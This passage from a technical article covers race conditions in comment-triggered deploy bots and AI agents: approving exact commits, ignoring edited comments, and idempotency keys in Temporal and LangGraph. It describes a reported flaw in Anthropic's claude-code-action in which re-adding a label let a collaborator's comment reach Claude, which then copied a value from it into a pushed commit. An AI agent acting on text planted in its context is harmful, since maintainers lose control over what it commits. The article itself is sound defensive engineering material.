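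GitHub's own component for deploying by comment, branch-deploy, refused to deploy if the latest commit was dated after the comment. This defence didn't work, because the date in a commit comes from the author's computer. In a test by GitHub Security Lab, a script checked for the deployment comment twice a second and, once it appeared, pushed a commit that the researcher had made earlier. The date didn't even have to be faked, because the commit really was older than the comment.

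The attack fails if the repository requires approval for pull requests, because a new commit cancels earlier approvals and branch-deploy then refuses to run. But GitHub had only recommended this setting. Six weeks after the report, GitHub released a version of branch-deploy with a confirmation step.

### Approving one exact commit

The best cure is for the maintainer to name the commit in the command, as in the "/ok-to-test" command that Alauda documents. The bot then does this:

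```
latest = latest commit on the pull request
if command.commit != latest: refuse
deploy(command.commit)
```

Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the author can't change the code and keep the identifier. GitHub Security Lab advises using `head.sha` (a commit) in workflows instead of `head.ref` (a branch, which can move). GitHub also has a CodeQL rule that detects workflows where the branch can change after the security check.

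The third line matters most because it deploys A even if the author pushes B just after the comparison. If it deployed the branch, the bot could deploy B instead. The comparison only stops a maintainer from deploying an old version by mistake.

The command should contain all 40 digits of the commit's identifier. People often shorten identifiers to seven digits, which allows only about 268 million values. An author could make small changes to a malicious commit until its identifier began with the same seven digits as the approved commit's, which a computer can do in minutes.

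Copying a 40-digit commit identifier is tedious, so a bot might instead reply with the identifier it found and wait for the maintainer to confirm. This is safe only if the maintainer compares that identifier with the one they reviewed, and people who confirm deployments every day may stop comparing them.

A bot on GitLab can take the commit from the event, but this protects only against changes made after the event. If the author pushes B at 10:01 while the maintainer is still reading A on a page they opened earlier, the event will contain B's identifier. The identifier has to come from the version the maintainer read.

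Even an exact commit doesn't determine all the code that runs. Projects that used tj-actions/changed-files by its version tag got the altered code without changing any of their own files. A commit fully describes a deployment only if it also identifies outside components by exact version rather than by a movable tag.

### Text that changes after the trigger

The example bot's three commands are safe from later edits because `parse` reads the copy of the comment in the event and nothing fetches the comment again. A bot that summarises issues or fixes bugs is more exposed. A maintainer may read a harmless bug report and ask the agent to fix the bug, and the reporter may then replace the text before the agent fetches it.

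| Defence | What the agent reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the text in the event | The text as it was at the trigger | The event doesn't contain earlier comments |
| Compare a digest | The fetched text, if it still matches | Any edit stops the job, even a corrected typo |
| Ignore later edits | Only comments that nobody has edited since the trigger | Depends on the right trigger time |

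The simplest choice is to use the text in the event, where GitHub includes both the new comment and the issue it belongs to. But if the job waits in a queue, the project has to store the raw text there, which breaks the second rule. To avoid this, the queue can hold only the issue's number and an HMAC digest of its text. The bot recomputes the digest when it fetches the issue, and if the two digests differ, it asks the maintainer to look again.

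For a long thread, a cut-off time is more practical, since the bot would otherwise need a digest of every comment before the trigger. The bot discards anything posted or edited after the cut-off. It can't recover the earlier wording of an edited comment, so the agent won't see any of that comment, even if the edit was an innocent correction.

None of the three shows what the maintainer read. If the reporter edits the issue a minute before the maintainer asks for a fix, the event contains the edited version and any digest would match it, but the maintainer's page may still show the old one.

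### How Anthropic's component handles edits

Anthropic's claude-code-action takes some text from the event and applies a time cut-off to the rest, but its developers added these protections one by one. In August 2025, Ashwin Bhat of Anthropic wrote the cut-off to guard against people editing an old comment after somebody had called Claude. It drops any comment created or edited after the triggering comment was created. Anthropic released it in version 1.0.3.

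The working version kept a comment if its last edit had the same timestamp as the trigger. GitHub's timestamps are in whole seconds, so an edit made less than a second after the trigger could pass the check. The working version also printed each rejected comment in full, presumably for debugging, which would have put a stranger's text in the workflow log. The developers may have changed both details before the release.

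The cut-off didn't cover the issue's title or body. Version 1.0.29 began taking the title from the event instead of fetching it later, according to Anthropic's *Releases*. In February 2026, Anthropic did the same for the body in version 1.0.45. Requiring the agent to use the event's copy of a field whenever one exists would have covered both from the start.

The August code also had no trigger time for a run that began with a label, so it kept every comment. A later version looked up the time in the issue's history, which led to the flaw that CodeAnt AI reported in August 2026. It took the time of the most recent event that added the same label, no matter who had added it. CodeAnt AI tested this sequence:

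1. At 10:01, a maintainer adds the label that starts Claude.
2. At 10:02, a collaborator who can manage labels but can't change code posts a comment.
3. At 10:03, the collaborator removes the label and adds it again.

If the maintainer's run hasn't yet looked up the history, it takes 10:03 as the trigger time and treats the comment as older. In all three test runs, Claude copied a value from the collaborator's comment into a file, then committed and pushed it. Without the second label event, the comment never reached the prompt.

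The comment contained only a value, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would not have caught it. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity on 13 August, and CodeAnt AI knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August. The researchers mainly recommend taking the cut-off from the same event that passed the permission check.

A maintainer can easily miss all of this, because neither Anthropic's *Security* page nor its *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains the cut-off. The *Security* page does offer a useful extra option to pass on comments only from named accounts, so strangers can't post or edit a comment to get text into the thread that Claude reads.

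### Should an edited comment count as a new command?

A bot with powerful commands should not respond to edited comments. Anthropic's example workflow and the one for branch-deploy both respond only to newly created comments.

The main reason is that GitHub lets anyone with write access to a repository edit other people's comments, and an edited comment keeps its original author. Suppose a developer has write access but isn't on the list for "/deploy staging". If the bot accepted edits, the developer could change a maintainer's old comment to "/deploy staging", and a check of the comment's author would pass. A bot that must accept edits has to check who made the edit as well. It also needs a new deduplication key for each edit, because the comment's number stays the same.

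If the bot ignores edits, a contributor who mistypes "/retest" has to post another comment, and editing or deleting a comment doesn't cancel the command. If commands can wait in a queue for a long time, the bot could fetch the comment just before acting and drop the command if the comment has been deleted or its digest has changed. This check can only cancel a command, so an edit still can't create one.

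### Repeats that begin inside the agent

Suppose an agent has to deploy a commit, watch the staging server for ten minutes and post a report. It may deploy the commit twice for several reasons. The deployment may exceed the time limit set in the agent's software, so the software reports an error and tries again. The run may crash or pause for approval, then repeat earlier steps when it resumes. Or the software may shorten a long conversation and leave out the deployment, so the model has no record of deploying and may do it again.

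Durable-execution systems save the result of each finished step so that a run can continue after a crash. In Temporal, one such system, the steps are called activities. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, if a worker finishes an activity but crashes before reporting it, Temporal has no record of the result and runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that an activity with retries will appear as completed exactly once, but the activity's code may run several times.

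If one activity looks up a record, calls a service and writes a file, Temporal repeats all three steps when the write fails. Developers can split the work into three activities, but this makes the history longer.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, also repeats work after a pause. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a resumed run restarts the node (the function that contains the pause) from the beginning, rather than from the line where it stopped. If the node creates an audit record and then asks for approval, it creates another record when the run resumes. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

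Putting the action after the pause isn't enough if a node can pause more than once. LangChain's own example has a tool that asks for approval and then sends an email, and a node that runs every tool call the model has requested. Suppose the model requests three emails at once. By LangGraph's rules, this happens:

| Event | Emails the node sends |
|---|---|
| The user approves the first email | First |
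| The user approves the second | First, second |
| The user approves the third | First, second, third |

The node restarts each time and reuses the approvals it already has, so it sends six emails instead of three. With *n* emails to approve, it sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends wrapping each action in its own task. LangGraph saves the result of a finished task and reuses it on the next restart, so the node wouldn't send the first email again. A task that starts but doesn't finish still runs again, so LangChain also advises using idempotency keys or checking for an existing result.

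LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order, which creates another time-of-check gap. Suppose a node asks whether to deploy, and the maintainer approves. If the restarted node skips that question because something has changed, and instead asks whether to delete the old version, it will take the earlier approval as the answer. LangChain warns developers not to skip questions like this. A safer design stores what the maintainer approved, including the commit, and checks that the action matches before carrying it out.

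### Why the model's arguments make a poor key

Idempotency keys can also protect an agent's own requests, if a repeated request carries the same key. AWS's guidance *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key by hashing the workflow ID, task type and request body, and warns against generating a new random key for each retry.

This works if the software resends the same request. But if a crash loses the model's answer and the software asks the model again, the model may word the request differently:

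| Attempt | Report | Key from the arguments | Key from the run and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | "Staging is healthy." | 7c1e... | run-81/report |
| After the crash | "The staging server looks healthy." | e05a... | run-81/report |

If the key is derived from the arguments, the service can't identify these as the same report, so it posts both. Such a key can also block a repeat that the agent needs. If the agent runs a test twice to check whether a failure was a fluke, both requests have the same arguments, so the service returns the first result instead of running the test again.

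The surrounding program should therefore generate the key without input from the model. Temporal suggests combining the run and activity identifiers, a combination that stays the same across retries but differs between runs.

The program should also save the model's request before carrying it out, and resend the saved request after a crash. If it asked the model again, the service could receive the old idempotency key with new wording, which Jena and Dalal's proposal treats as an error. The saved requests need the same care as any other log. Temporal stores the arguments and results of a workflow's activities in its history, so passing a raw issue to an activity puts a copy there, including any access key in the issue. Passing only the issue's number and fetching the text inside the activity avoids that copy, as long as the activity doesn't return the text.

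A key made from the run and a step counter still doesn't stop a model from repeating an action by mistake, because the program counts a second deployment request as a new step and issues a new key. The maintainer can prevent this by listing the actions each command allows, such as one deployment and one report. The second deployment request then gets the same key as the first, and the program returns the earlier result with a note that the deployment has already happened. If the second request names a different commit, the program should refuse it.

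The run's identifier should come from the bot's record of the comment. If an operator restarts the whole job, Temporal gives the new run a new identifier, and a key based on that new identifier would allow a second deployment.

Some services don't support idempotency keys. Developers can then tell the software not to retry, but they need to check exactly what each setting limits. AWS offers an "at-most-once" setting for steps in its durable-execution system, but the limit applies to each attempt, so a step can still run several times if the developer leaves automatic retries on.

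### A hint that a tool is safe to repeat

The Model Context Protocol lets developers set `idempotentHint` to true for a tool if repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. Software that connects to the tool could use this hint to decide whether to retry after a timeout. The hint defaults to false, so if the developer leaves it out, the software should assume that a repeated call may have a further effect.

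The label only describes the tool's behavior, and the protocol doesn't enforce it. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires software to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells developers never to base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted one. An honest developer can also apply the label wrongly, for instance to a tool that sends an email each time it updates a record. The label also applies only to calls with the same arguments, so it gives no assurance about a request that the model has reworded.

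A developer can test for repeats by replacing the deployment service with a stand-in that supports keys and counts its deployments. The test should stop the worker after each step, drop some of the service's replies, and use a scripted model that rewords its request or sends a second deployment request. After the run recovers, the stand-in should have deployed only the commit the maintainer approved, and only once.
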